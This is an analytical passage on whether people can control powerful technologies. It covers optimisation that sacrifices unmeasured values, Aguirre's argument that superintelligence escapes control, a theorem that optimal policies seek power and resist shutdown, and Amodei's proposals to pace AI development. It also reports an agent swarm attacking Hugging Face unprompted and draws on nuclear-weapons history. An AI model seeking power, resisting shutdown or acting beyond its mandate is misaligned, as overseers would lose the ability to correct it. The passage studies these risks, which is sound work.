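Suppose a school divides ten hours a week between reading and writing, a test measures only reading, and the real value of the teaching is the hours of reading multiplied by the hours of writing. The school begins with two hours of reading and eight of writing, for a value of 16, then moves time into reading to raise test scores. At five hours each, the value is 25. At eight hours of reading and two of writing, it is back to 16, and at ten hours of reading it is zero. Test scores rise throughout, and anyone who checked during the first few steps would also have found that pupils were better off.

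The theorem applies when people value several things and always prefer more of each. Those things must draw on limited resources, so that at the limit more of one means less of another. The objective must include only some of them and must increase with each one it includes. The system must also keep improving its score as far as the limits allow. Under these conditions, if the process converges, everything the objective leaves out will be at its lowest possible level.

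People end up worse off overall than they started only when the gains in what the objective measures cannot make up for what is lost. If the value of the teaching were the sum of the hours instead of their product, it would be ten however the school divided them, and losing all the writing lessons would not lower it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave exact conditions under which value falls without limit.

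Real systems often don't meet the theorem's conditions. Most organisations stop well short of maximising their measured scores, and some unmeasured things improve along with the measured ones, as when pupils who read more also write better. But a stronger optimiser gets closer to the extreme case, which is why the theorem worries people who study advanced AI. Researchers need experiments to find out whether trained AI systems behave like the optimiser in the theorem.

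Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two ways to avoid the problem. The designer can penalise changes to things that the objective does not mention, or people can keep revising the objective as they see the results. The second method, adaptive response, works only if the revisions come before too much damage has been done. In the school example, someone would have to step in soon after the five-hour mark, while test scores were still going up.

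### Aguirre's argument about superintelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre combines several of these arguments in *Control Inversion* (2025). Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. He argues that people could not keep meaningful control of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than they are. He defines meaningful control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

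He gives three reasons. Control would put people in conflict with an opponent that was faster and better at strategy. Even if the system shared people's aims, it would think too fast and too deeply for them to supervise it meaningfully. And competition would push developers to delegate more and weaken their safeguards. The third reason is a claim about firms and governments, so it depends on the same mixed evidence as other claims about competition.

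Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, made an older form of the argument from conflict when he explained how a machine could learn to beat its own designer at a game. Adam Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, lists the conditions: all the legal moves are knowable, there is a clear standard for scoring them, and the player can adjust its moves to score higher. Chess meets these conditions. Elsewhere, nobody can list all the moves, and people can change the rules or take away the machine's access to the board. A superintelligence might win anyway, but Wiener's argument does not prove that it would.

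It is also uncertain whether there would be a conflict. A theorem proved by Alexander Turner and colleagues supports Aguirre here. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises it as showing that optimal policies tend to acquire and keep power when the environment has certain symmetries. The intuition is that most goals are easier to reach with more options, and a machine that is switched off has hardly any. But training does not reliably produce optimal policies. The theorem also describes a tendency across the range of possible goals, and developers do not pick goals from that range at random.

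Other formal work describes systems that would not resist. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define shutdown instructability and prove that a system with this property shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. The proof shows that this property would be enough for control, but not how to build a system that has it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* calls it an open question whether a system capable of resisting correction can be made to accept it.

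Six years before Aguirre's paper, Elkus made a more general complaint about arguments of this kind. He compared them to horror stories in which the creature is hostile, can adapt to anything and sees through every trap, while every human defence has a flaw. Once a writer assumes all this, nobody can stop the creature, and no research could help. The complaint is only partly fair to Aguirre, who gives reasons for thinking the gap in ability would be large, but it does mean that his argument depends on those reasons.

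His main reason is speed. He asks readers to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of their company. While this person sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or about ten working weeks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reviewed the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 435*, and called the analogy "quite persuasive" (Clark, 2025). He explained that the well-meaning staff would work around a boss who was hardly ever available, until the company was in effect running itself.

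The analogy does not assume that the AI is hostile, which makes it harder to dismiss than the argument from conflict. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Aguirre distinguished between a safe AI and one that is under control. He compared a safe AI to parents, who try hard to look after their children even though the children do not control them.

The delay equation supports part of this. If a company runs fifty times faster, the longest delay its controller can tolerate is fifty times shorter. But the same equation implies that the chief executive could slow the company down, for example by making important decisions wait for a signature. A faster controller, perhaps another AI system, could also handle routine corrections, although people would then have to control that system too. The equation does not model whether the staff would respect the signature requirement or whether competitors would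 give the company time to wait.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to test the idea that a more intelligent system could get far ahead, though it does not discuss Aguirre's analogy. In the simulation, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses, and every test takes a fixed time. Intelligence is the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If one hypothesis in ten would work, an agent with an intelligence of 0.9 succeeds in 91% of its tests and one with 0.1 succeeds in 19%, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. However rare the good hypotheses are, the first agent cannot be more than nine times as fast (0.9/0.1).

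Waiting for experiments mattered more than intelligence. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis still needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, as it might in a laboratory, but 9.4 when each test took one unit, as it might on a computer. Luuk then required authorisation for some steps in the faster setting. This reduced the 0.9 agent's advantage over the 0.1 agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because waiting made up a much larger share of the better agent's time.

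The ceiling of nine is a mathematical result, but it follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence. His model leaves out the possibility that a cleverer scientist might also invent a quicker test or run many tests at once. He accepts that his argument is weaker for work done entirely on computers, which is most of what Aguirre's fast company would do. The simulation is a good reply to anyone who expects a superintelligence to master new physical technologies within days, but a weaker reply to the claim that people could not keep up with what AI systems do online.

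Aguirre draws on results from control theory and computer science for his claims about complexity. Neither Ashby's law nor the proof about harmful programs shows that people could never control a superintelligence, and Aguirre does not quite claim this. He accepts that developers might keep control with formally verified systems if they took extreme care and expanded the systems' abilities gradually, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. seL4 gives some support to his pessimism, because its engineers needed twenty person-years for a small program that people had written to a precise specification. No such specification exists for an AI model.

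## Planning ahead or correcting course when effects cannot be foreseen

Nobody has ever predicted all the effects a technology would have on society, and some sociologists and philosophers have argued that nobody can. If they are right, people who want to direct a technology must rely partly on noticing and correcting mistakes.

### Why effects are hard to foresee

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why actions have unexpected results. People may not know enough, and finding out more takes time they need for other things. They may assume that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so badly that they ignore whatever else will follow. They may feel that their values require an action, whatever it leads to. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton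 thought that Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organise, which slowed the process Marx had predicted.

More research would help with ignorance and error, but it would not make people less impatient. It could even make some forecasts less accurate, because people are more likely to act on a convincing forecast and so change the outcome. A good warning about a technology may therefore look foolish afterwards, because people heeded it and prevented the harm. Merton also pointed out that unforeseen results are not always bad.

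In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the future is unpredictable in principle to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. New knowledge strongly affects the course of history, he reasoned, but nobody can predict its growth by scientific methods, because anyone who knew today what scientists will find out tomorrow would already have found it out.

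This still leaves room for forecasting. Popper accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. People can also predict that a technology will improve, even if they don't know how. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. He was roughly right, although he could not have described all the methods engineers would use. But nobody could have worked out from his forecast that chips would lead to social media, or what social media would do to newspapers.

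### Collingridge's dilemma

Like Hughes, the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge thought that technologies become harder to change as they age. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that this creates a dilemma, because early on people do not know enough about a technology's harms to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

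*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that controlling a technology takes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as well as knowledge of the harm. Political support may come only after the harm is plain to everyone. Politics is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares it to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. AI models, meanwhile, went in four years from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at the large AI companies, he notes.

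Still, the dilemma is a matter of degree. If people learn about a technology quickly, or come to depend on it slowly, there will be a period in which they know enough and can still act. Collingridge's advice was mostly about how to make that period longer:

- Keep options open, by developing several technologies instead of relying on one.
- Prefer choices that are insensitive to error. People should be able to discover and fix a mistake quickly, and the wrong choice should turn out only slightly worse than the right one.
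- Prefer a low control cost, which is the cost of applying the remedy. If nobody knows that cost in advance, choose the option with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if it fails.
- Prefer small units that people can build quickly and that need little special infrastructure.

A country that expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity could order one large power station that takes ten years to build, or twenty small ones that take a year each. The large station may produce cheaper power. But if demand turns out to be half what planners expected, they can stop after ten small stations, whereas half a large one is useless. Collingridge found the same inflexibility in tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

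He also described how planners can hide a mistake from themselves, which he called the hedging circle. They forecast high demand for energy and build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers get used to plentiful power and use more of it, so the forecast looks correct. Experts can make this worse when they depend on the organisations whose technology they assess. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s a single leading authority on lead in the environment largely determined the level of exposure that officials wrongly accepted as safe.

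Advanced AI does well on some of Collingridge's criteria and badly on others. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers within hours, but it cannot withdraw one that it has published for anyone to download. The data centres that train these models are large, expensive and specialised, all features he warned against.

Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation usually quote the dilemma and neglect Collingridge's remedies. They also point out that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or give them influence over richer and better organised groups. This matters because people often disagree about whether something is a mistake. The Skolt herders who did well out of the snowmobile would hardly have wanted to reverse its adoption. Genus and Stirling also doubt that small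 steps are enough for urgent, large-scale problems such as climate change. Small steps can add up to a transformation, but Genus and Stirling accept that this only partly answers the difficulty.

### The case for adaptive response

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, or predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, or coping with dangers after they appear. His favourite example was jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it the rest of the time. Someone who avoided jogging because of the first risk would end up less safe. He thought a rule against trying anything until someone proves it harmless would prevent many discoveries that save lives.

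Wildavsky still recommended anticipation where people can predict a danger and also know what to do about it. For example, a town on a river that floods every spring should build a flood wall. If people lack either kind of knowledge, they may spend their money on the wrong defense, so he wanted them to put more into general resources such as wealth, skills and communications, which help against many dangers.

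Several writers have applied this reasoning to AI. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, published *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI* in 2025. She took "dynamist" from the writer Virginia Postrel, who used it for people who trust open-ended experiment and correction more than central plans. Toner takes the danger from AI seriously, but she noticed that many plans to reduce it give a few people tight control over who may build what. She was looking for a safety plan without such control and did not claim to have a complete one.

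In another essay that year, Toner proposed using the time between the building of the first AI system with a dangerous ability and the point when many others can match it. The first system usually costs a great deal to build, but matching it later becomes much cheaper. She calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. Governments probably cannot permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading, but they can use the buffer to prepare. If AI becomes good at finding flaws in software, for instance, the owners of important software can use it to repair the flaws before most criminals have it. The buffer is much less useful if the company that builds the first system cannot control that system.

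*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sorts the possible preparations by when they take effect. People can avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it so that it doesn't cause an initial harm, or remedy that harm to limit its spread. For example, criminal penalties might deter an attack on a hospital's computers, better security might block it, and backups might limit the damage. Bernardi and colleagues also apply the scheme to society's loss of control to AI decision-makers. They recommend adaptation alongside limits on AI development, because they expect such limits to become harder to maintain as more people become able to build capable systems.

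Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in making resilience their main policy. They favour measures that would be useful whether or not AI spreads as slowly as they expect, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, since one failure could then affect everyone. Later in 2025, they explained in a guide to their argument that by "normal" they did not mean predictable. They still think that adaptation depends on the speed of change. In a November 2025 article in *Asterisk*, they and forecasters who expect much faster change agreed that AI able to do nearly all human work would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future.

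Rules can also develop by trial and error. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades, so companies should publish rough safety commitments early and improve them as they learn. A company might promise, for example, not to release a model that can help someone build a certain kind of weapon unless specified protections are in place. He asked critics to focus less on the commitments' lack of rigour and more on whether companies keep revising them and resolve the open questions. This seems sensible where the alternative is no rule at all. But if a company can revise its own promises, learning from experience does not stop it from weakening them, perhaps when they start to cost money.

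### When one mistake is final

Von Neumann's small, correct decisions and Collingridge's easily applied remedies both depend on people still being there to make the next decision. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned whether they would be. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, and people could not put it back.

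Nick Bostrom asked readers to imagine that physicists had discovered a way to make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Billions of people would then have had the means to destroy a city, and a few of them would have done it. Nobody in 1930 could have ruled out such a method. By luck, nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are very hard to make.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes a great deal. By devastation, Bostrom meant something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of half its economic output for more than a decade. Two of the changes he considered were policing that could stop almost anyone before they acted, and a form of global government that could stop states. The policing might require everybody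 to wear a device with cameras and microphones, which he ironically called a freedom tag. He did not claim to have proved the hypothesis or to know that these measures would be worth it.

The case for waiting to regulate a technology depends heavily on whether people can correct a mistake, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government can restrict a new technology now, which costs 30 and prevents all harm, or wait and see. There is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. If people can correct the harm, they lose 20 before they notice it and spend 10 correcting it, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (20 + 10) = 6. If they cannot correct it, they lose 1,000, and the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. Compared with the 30 it costs to restrict the technology now, waiting is better if the harm can be corrected and much worse if it cannot.

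Usually nobody knows in advance whether the harm could be corrected. Let *q* be the chance that the harm, if it comes, could not be. The expected loss from waiting is then 6 + 194*q*, which exceeds 30 when *q* is above about 12%. With these numbers, the government should restrict the technology above that threshold, even if any harm would most likely be correctable.

But the example treats restriction as safe, and the powers in Bostrom's extreme case would not be. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could last a very long time, partly because its subjects would have no freer countries to compare it with. This would also be a final mistake, and Bostrom himself saw the danger. If restriction carried a 5% chance of a tyranny that was also counted as a loss of 1,000, its expected loss would rise from 30 to 80, and waiting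 would be better unless *q* was above about 38%.

Some restrictions require weaker powers than these. If only a few companies with enormous data centres can build a dangerous technology, a government can inspect those companies and leave everyone else alone. Bostrom's problem is hardest when a dangerous technology is cheap, so it makes sense to prepare while it is still expensive. Toner wants governments to use this same period, so she and Bostrom disagree less about early preparations than about what to do if they fail.

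### Slowing down to buy time

Besides restricting a technology or waiting to see what happens, a government or company can slow it down, so that people find more of the mistakes while they can still correct them. In the equation for a delayed controller, halving the growth rate helped as much as halving the delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed this for AI in September 2026. Companies had begun to use AI to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and he feared this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

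Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. He wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, but he did not ask any company to stop training models. He also wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

Amodei's argument fits Collingridge's dilemma well. In 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, he thought the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He says current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. In Collingridge's terms, developers now know enough to make corrections and still have time to make them. Amodei is guessing at the size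 of the benefit, because nobody has measured how much a year of research reduces the risk.

The invented example can include pacing as well. Suppose that slowing down costs 5 and halves the chance that the harm is beyond correction. These are the expected costs:

| Chance that harm is beyond correction | Wait | Slow down | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 11 | 30 |
| 10% | 25.4 | 20.7 | 30 |
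| 30% | 64.2 | 40.1 | 30 |

Slowing down has the lowest expected loss when the chance is between about 5% and 20%. But if people waste the extra time, slowing down doesn't halve anything, and its expected loss is always 5 more than that of waiting.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the proposal into principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Authorities could block a model that posed unacceptable risks or lacked protections to match its abilities. A company would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

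The waiting period would have little effect on slow development and a large effect on fast development. If a company takes 360 days to produce each generation, a 75-day wait makes the cycle about a fifth longer. If AI has cut the work to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle three and a half times as long. A company could produce at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. Similarly, in Luuk's simulation, required authorisations held back the more intelligent agent most. The rule would not limit how much a model could improve in one generation, and companies might split a big improvement into steps too small to trigger the wait.

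Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of the wait that Amodei wants the law to impose, and has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The trial wait is much shorter than the one he wants, perhaps because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

Some critics object to who would be in charge. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company staff they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He expects the relationship to be more like the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. This was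 a strong objection to the voluntary scheme in September. The November principles partly address it by giving public authorities the power to block models, but a law would still have to settle who pays the evaluators.

Others think pacing is too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, from Common Dreams, quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence. He considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate. If he is right, a few more months would not be enough, and the example's assumption that slowing down halves the danger is far too optimistic.

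Slowing AI development could also do harm. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a one-year delay could lead to a great many deaths. The delay would cause fewer deaths if clinical trials, rather than the abilities of AI models, set the pace of new treatments, because slower AI development would then delay the cures by less.

Rivalry between governments may be the hardest problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan to combine a slowdown with limits on China's access to advanced chips, so that China could not use the time to catch up. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China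 back. It is hard to ask a rival to cooperate while trying to keep it behind, although the two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents. Stanton's (2026) *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* reported that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and may pass a bill, but the president may oppose it.

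### Whether control is worth wanting

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger questioned an assumption shared by everyone in these debates, that control is good if its drawbacks are acceptable. He thought the desire for control was part of the problem. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he observed that people become more determined to master technology the more it threatens to escape them. He thought they were missing a deeper danger, that modern technology accustoms people to seeing everything as a stock of resources. A power station on the Rhine, for example, makes the river a supplier of water pressure. In his view, people eventually see one another as resources too, and better control of the power station does not prevent this.

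Heidegger later recommended that people use technical devices while remaining free to let go of them. This is reasonable for a device like a telephone, but he gave little guidance on which technologies to refuse. His approach also hides important differences. In a 1949 lecture, he said that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in extermination camps. In saying so, he lost sight of what people most need to control. He does have a point about habits of mind, since a society could control its machines perfectly and still treat people as supplies.

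The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the desire for control in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). He thinks there is a real risk that AI systems will seize power, and he does not believe that kindness will remove it. One of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who lived gently among Alaskan bears for many summers until one killed him. But Carlsmith also worries about where distrust leads. If an AI system is dangerous because its values differ slightly from one's own and it might become very powerful, the same reasoning seems to apply to other people. Anyone who followed that reasoning all the way would want to control the whole future personally.

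Carlsmith's answer draws on how people with different values already live together. They respect boundaries, share power and compromise without first insisting on agreement about everything. He thinks people should extend some of this to AI systems, particularly if those systems turn out to matter morally, while still guarding against a takeover. This is attractive, but the arrangements he describes work partly because no one person is strong enough to ignore everybody else, and they might not hold with an AI system that is. He also takes seriously C. S. Lewis's warning that power over nature tends to become the power of some people over others, including those not yet born. Parents shape their children's values too, so it is hard to say how much influence over later generations is too much.

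In *A New Control Problem? Humanoid Robots, Artificial Intelligence, and the Value of Control* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm asks when control of AI is good in itself. People admire self-control and condemn those who want complete control over another person. Nyholm suggests that control of an AI system is admirable when it resembles self-control, as it might if the system were an extension of the user's own mind. The more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, even if the robot feels nothing, because of what that wish represents. Designers can avoid much of this problem by not making machines that look and act like people. The problem would be harder to avoid if AI systems had interests of their own, since safety might then require control that would be wrong to have over a person.

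## What the makers of nuclear weapons wanted and what followed

The physicists who began work on nuclear weapons had no doubt that control was desirable. They recorded their aims in letters, reports and petitions, so we can compare those aims with what happened.

### From the chain reaction to Hiroshima

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech and soon thought of a way it might be done. If an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would double at every step. About 80 steps would use up a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second. Szilard did not yet know that uranium was the right element, because nobody realised that its nucleus could split until the end of 1938.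 Rutherford knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive, but he was wrong because he could not foresee this discovery, which is the difficulty Popper described.

Szilard tried to control the technology before it existed. He assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and early in 1939 he asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject. A group in Paris published anyway. American physicists stopped publishing such work the following year, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

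Szilard acted out of fear of a German atomic bomb. In August 1939 he helped draft a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, argued that no shelter would protect people from the weapon, so the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of another.

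In late 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near having an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. The scientists' original reason for the work, fear of a German bomb, was gone. However, the government had never promised to use the bomb only as a deterrent, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

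On 1 June 1945 a government committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Ten days later a group of Chicago scientists objected in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which argued that a surprise attack would make other countries distrust any later American offer to give the weapon up. It proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. For readers who thought agreement was hopeless, it added that if an arms race was coming anyway, the United States should put off revealing the bomb and use the time to extend its lead.

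Some of the Franck Report's forecasts were very good. The report said that secrecy would fail because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, and that a monopoly on uranium would fail because a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some. It estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, in August 1949. But the report also predicted that an arms race would probably lead to war, and that the United States might have to scatter its cities to survive. Franck and his colleagues didn't know how much Soviet spies had already reported. Because of that spying, the United States had little to gain by keeping quiet.

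*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) was milder. Szilard and 69 colleagues accepted that the bomb might be effective against Japan, but asked the president not to use it unless Japan had first refused surrender terms that were public and detailed. According to the same museum, neither the president nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. The two bombs killed between 150,000 and 246,000 people by the end of 1945.

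The makers of the atomic bomb disagreed about how to use it, and some favoured what the government did. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists in July 1945, 46% favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 15% favoured whatever use would end the war fastest. A panel of senior physicists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

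### Plans for international control

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before it was finished and to begin talks on controlling it. He wanted scientists in every country to exchange information freely, so that nobody could prepare weapons in secret. The two leaders rejected the idea and agreed to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

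Yet within two years the American government had adopted something even more radical. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the conditions that led to this: a catastrophic war had discredited ordinary politics, the public expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in the next war, and the scientists were suddenly famous. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included Oppenheimer produced the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, named after the two officials who oversaw it. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from cheating while it ran its own uranium plants. An international authority would therefore own the world's uranium and run every dangerous step of production. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

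The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations that June. It would have punished violators swiftly, ended the great powers' veto on atomic matters, and started with a survey of Soviet uranium. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan to ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and keep the veto.

The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans could then walk away. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The veto mattered less than the argument over it suggested because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the only real penalty for a great power that broke the agreement was war. In December, ten countries voted for the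 American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was in effect a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than one sufficient cause. The two governments distrusted each other, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The United States also began testing bombs at Bikini Atoll about two weeks after Baruch's speech. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn against learning too much from the outcome, since one large shock might have changed it. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) draws a more modest lesson, that one powerful authority may be less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments set up in 1957, fits this lesson. It owns no uranium mines, but its inspectors check civilian plants in most of the world.

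### The arms race

After the Soviet test, American officials considered building a hydrogen bomb, which uses an ordinary atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion. The General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met in October 1949 with Oppenheimer as chair. All eight members present opposed a crash programme. Six said that the country should never build such a weapon, because it might become a weapon of genocide. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other nations to renounce it too. All eight argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

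President Truman overruled them in January 1950. By one account, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb and, when told they could, said there was no choice. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, against the advice of another panel that Oppenheimer chaired. The Soviet Union tested a smaller device the next year and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

American restraint probably would not have prevented this. Soviet physicists were studying the hydrogen bomb before Truman decided, and Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. That supports the theory that competition forces governments to develop such weapons. But nobody offered Stalin a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which would have been fairly easy to check because other countries can detect such huge explosions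 from far away.

Zaidi and Dafoe report that the number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 in 1959. From 1949 to 1959 it doubled about every eighteen months. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the world total reached about 70,300 in 1986. No government had set out to create a world with 70,000 warheads. The table gives the same group's estimates for 2026, including retired warheads that are still intact.

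| Country | First test | Warheads, start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 1949 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |
| Israel | none confirmed | 90 |
| **Total** | | **12,187** |

The number of nuclear weapons in the world has fallen by 83% since its peak. Kristensen and colleagues say most of the fall came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended, although officials often credit recent treaties. Some of the cuts resulted from treaties, and others were announced by Presidents Bush and Gorbachev in 1991 without negotiating a treaty. Governments were able to reverse the arms race when they feared each other less.

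The fall in the total number of warheads is also close to ending. It continues only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling warheads they retired earlier. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the number of warheads available for military use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that by the 1970s there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. By the end of that decade there were about seven, and there are nine now. Kennedy was describing a possibility and arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so his may be one of the warnings Merton described, which don't come true because people act on them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, Sweden gave up its programme, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan handed over the Soviet weapons on their soil.

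One explanation is that the material for a bomb is hard to produce. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind that works in a bomb, and separating it takes a large and expensive plant. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money on producing material and only a small part on designing weapons. The need to produce this material slows a bomb programme and gives inspectors something to look for. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Pakistan and North Korea built bombs while much richer countries, such as Japan and Germany, did not try.

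Treaties may explain some of the difference. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five countries keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and all other members promise not to acquire any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Sceptics say that countries signed because they did not want the bomb in the first place. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in a 2016 study and still found that joining made a weapons programme less likely. The United States also did a lot to limit the spread of the bomb, by promising to defend Japan and West Germany and by pressing South Korea and Taiwan to stop their work. A few powerful governments were controlling the rest, which is one reason other countries resent the treaty.

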